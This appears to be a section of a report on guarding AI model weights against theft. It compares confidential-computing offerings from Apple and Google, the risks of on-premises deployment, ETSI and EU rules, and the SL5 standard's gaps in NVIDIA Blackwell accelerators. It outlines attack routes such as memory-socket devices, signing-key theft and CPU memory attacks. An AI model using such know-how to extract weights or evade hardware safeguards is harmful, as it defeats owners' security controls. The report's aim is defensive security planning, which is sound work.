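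Two of Private Cloud Compute's five core requirements protect users in ways that don't work for weights. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* lists stateless computation, meaning the server keeps no user data after answering, and non-targetability, meaning an attacker can't steer a chosen person's requests to a compromised server. Someone who breaks into one server would see only the requests that arrive there. But the weights have to stay in memory between requests, and every server or group of servers that runs the model needs a full copy, so a thief could target any of them.

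Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 to run Gemini models on personal data. According to Google's *Private AI Compute*, the service runs entirely on Google's own technology, including its TPU accelerators. InfoQ (2025) reports that it uses an AMD-based enclave. For the TPUs, which do the model's arithmetic, Google describes a "hardened TPU platform" with properties comparable to those of a typical enclave. Only attested programs run on these machines, administrators can't get into them, and the servers attest to one another before exchanging data. Google says it has also hardened the machines against physical theft of data.

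These measures would also make it harder for Google's own staff to copy Gemini's weights. But Google designs the chips, writes the software and runs the buildings, so its proof to users depends heavily on trust in Google. An outside model owner who wanted independence from the cloud provider would gain less from this setup than from one that used another company's chips.

### When the possible thief owns the building

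Some customers want a model on their own premises because their data can't leave. Google announced in 2025 that it would offer Gemini this way, on NVIDIA Blackwell servers with confidential computing. The customer has the machine indefinitely and controls its power, network and physical access. The customer can also buy an identical server to practise attacks on.

Each of the first three conditions is weaker in a customer's building. The customer has plenty of time to install a device in a memory socket, and no guard works for the model's owner. The owner can restrict its key service to the chips it shipped, which stops forged attestations from other machines, but the customer has those chips and may be able to steal their signing keys. The owner can keep the key service in its own building, but then the customer's machine needs an outside connection whenever it loads the model. A customer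 that doesn't allow outside connections needs a key service on site, where the customer can physically get to it.

Other safeguards also depend on the customer's cooperation. A limit on outgoing data does little when the customer runs the network and can carry a disk out of the building. If privacy rules prevent the owner from seeing prompts, the owner can't tell whether the customer is using the answers to train a competing model.

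With an enclave, stealing the weights still takes a deliberate attack rather than a simple file copy, and such an attack is hard to explain as an accident. That may be enough when the customer is a hospital or bank with a reputation to protect and little interest in a stolen model. The owner can also deter theft, though not prevent it, with tamper-evident seals, inspections and a different watermark in each customer's copy.

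The risk also grows with the number of sites. Suppose an owner installs the model at 50 sites, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of a successful theft. The chance of losing the weights somewhere within a year is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39%.

An owner could reasonably accept this for a model it expects to replace within months. If a model has dangerous capabilities, one theft would be enough to cause serious harm, so it makes sense to keep it off customers' premises until hardware can withstand attacks by its own operator.

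### What ETSI and the European Union require

An owner that rents machines or installs them on someone else's premises can use published standards to set terms for the operator. The European standards body ETSI has issued TS 104 033, a specification for AI computing platforms. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* reports that the specification covers protecting models in storage, in transit and during processing. Its mechanisms include confidential computing and hardware-bound decryption, which ties a model's key to particular hardware so that a copied file can't be decrypted on other machines. It also calls for separate keys for each customer, isolation between customers who share an accelerator, and detection of attempts to extract a model through its answers.

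These terms match several of the five conditions, but isolating customers from one another is easier than isolating them from the operator. An owner that wants protection from the operator would have to specify that in the contract, along with who controls the keys.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for both the model and its physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 helps them show that they comply. The code lists attested enclaves as a measure to apply, where appropriate, to unpublished weights in use, but companies can follow it without enclaves if they use other measures that achieve the same objective.

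American work is at an earlier stage. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop at the US standards institute, NIST (2026), listed talks on a government framework for AI data-centre security, a RAND standard for SL3, and the much more demanding *SL5 Standard*.

### Measuring current chips against SL5

A non-profit task force that includes security staff from AI companies released version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. It assumes an attacker with several years, up to $1 billion and the equivalent of 1,000 experts. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. This version covers only the requirements that take years to prepare.

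The protected network has no connection to any outside network. Within it, each Weight Enclave occupies a single building and has no network link to any other enclave. If a company needs to move out more data than the outbound cap allows, such as a full set of weights, it has to carry the data on encrypted physical media. Traffic between buildings on the wider network passes through two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one device doesn't expose the traffic.

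The buildings follow US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. They have no wireless devices, and normally no windows. Two people with the highest level of vetting have to be present at all times, and they escort everyone else. A skilled attacker can reconstruct data from radio emissions, so metal enclosures around the racks reduce them by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

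The drafters also require accelerators to protect the weights without relying on the host. The table compares their requirements with NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, using the drafters' gap analysis and evidence from earlier sections.

| Requirement for the accelerator | Purpose | NVIDIA Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| A built-in identity and a secure element for keys | The accelerator can prove what it is and keep its keys from the host | Has a built-in identity key, but a CPU enclave also holds the session keys |
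| Memory isolation that the accelerator controls | A host with full privileges can't read the weights | Depends on a CPU enclave |
| Signature checks on all code, including the small programs that do the arithmetic | Unapproved code never reaches the weights | Depends on a CPU enclave |
| Encrypted links between chips | Nobody can read data by tapping a cable or switch | Available |
| Tamper protection for the computing cores and memory | A physical attacker can't reach unencrypted data | NVIDIA's threat model excludes physical attacks |
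| Protection against harmful sequences of permitted operations | A host can't combine approved programs to export weights | No mechanism |

The most serious gaps are the dependence on a CPU enclave and the lack of protection against physical attack, because the cheapest known attacks target the CPU's memory. Those attacks would matter much less if the accelerator controlled its own isolation, as it does in the Ascend-CC prototype. Someone with a laboratory could still attack the accelerator, so the drafters want tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted.

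Owners can't fix these gaps with software alone. The paper notes that chip makers have to include the missing features before they send a design to the factory, and advises AI companies to negotiate while the architecture can still change. It also recommends that buyers test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, for example by checking that the chips reject unsigned firmware. It leaves open whether suitable accelerators will exist in time.

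Of the three settings, the owner's data centre fits this standard best. A cloud provider could build a separate facility to the same rules, but its staff would need the vetting that the standard prescribes. A customer's ordinary server room would fail because the customer's employees could enter without an escort. Even in its own building, a private company may not be able to vet people well enough to find a foreign agent. The standard leaves open whether governments would have to help, and whether a company can meaningfully certify its own building.

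### A public service needs a connection

A service that answers requests from the internet can't run on a network with no outside connections. The drafters mainly had in mind an AI company whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves. They expect such a model to be worth more for the company's own research than for sale to customers. Staff and AI agents would use it from inside the protected network.

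Under this arrangement, SL5 can protect a model only until the company offers it to the public. The company would then have to carry a copy of the weights to connected machines outside, which a thief could attack. The isolated network would still protect the next model and the research behind it. A company could also keep its strongest model inside and sell access only to weaker ones.

An owner could reuse much of the design to run a public service, including machines that run only signed code, a hardware cap on outgoing data, and a gateway between those machines and the internet. But anyone could then send input to the machines that hold the weights. The design document requires the owner to screen all outside data, including prompts, for hidden attacks and to have people review anything suspicious. It acknowledges that even the best current screening doesn't stop sophisticated attackers.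 Customers also expect answers in seconds, so a company can't hold their prompts for days of checking, as it can with training data.

Anthropic has begun to test how much of this is practical. In May 2026, it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main research systems under extreme security, mostly to measure how much the security measures would slow its staff, and had given physical security less attention. It plans to run some inference systems in isolated environments in the near future, but has not said whether customers will be able to use them.
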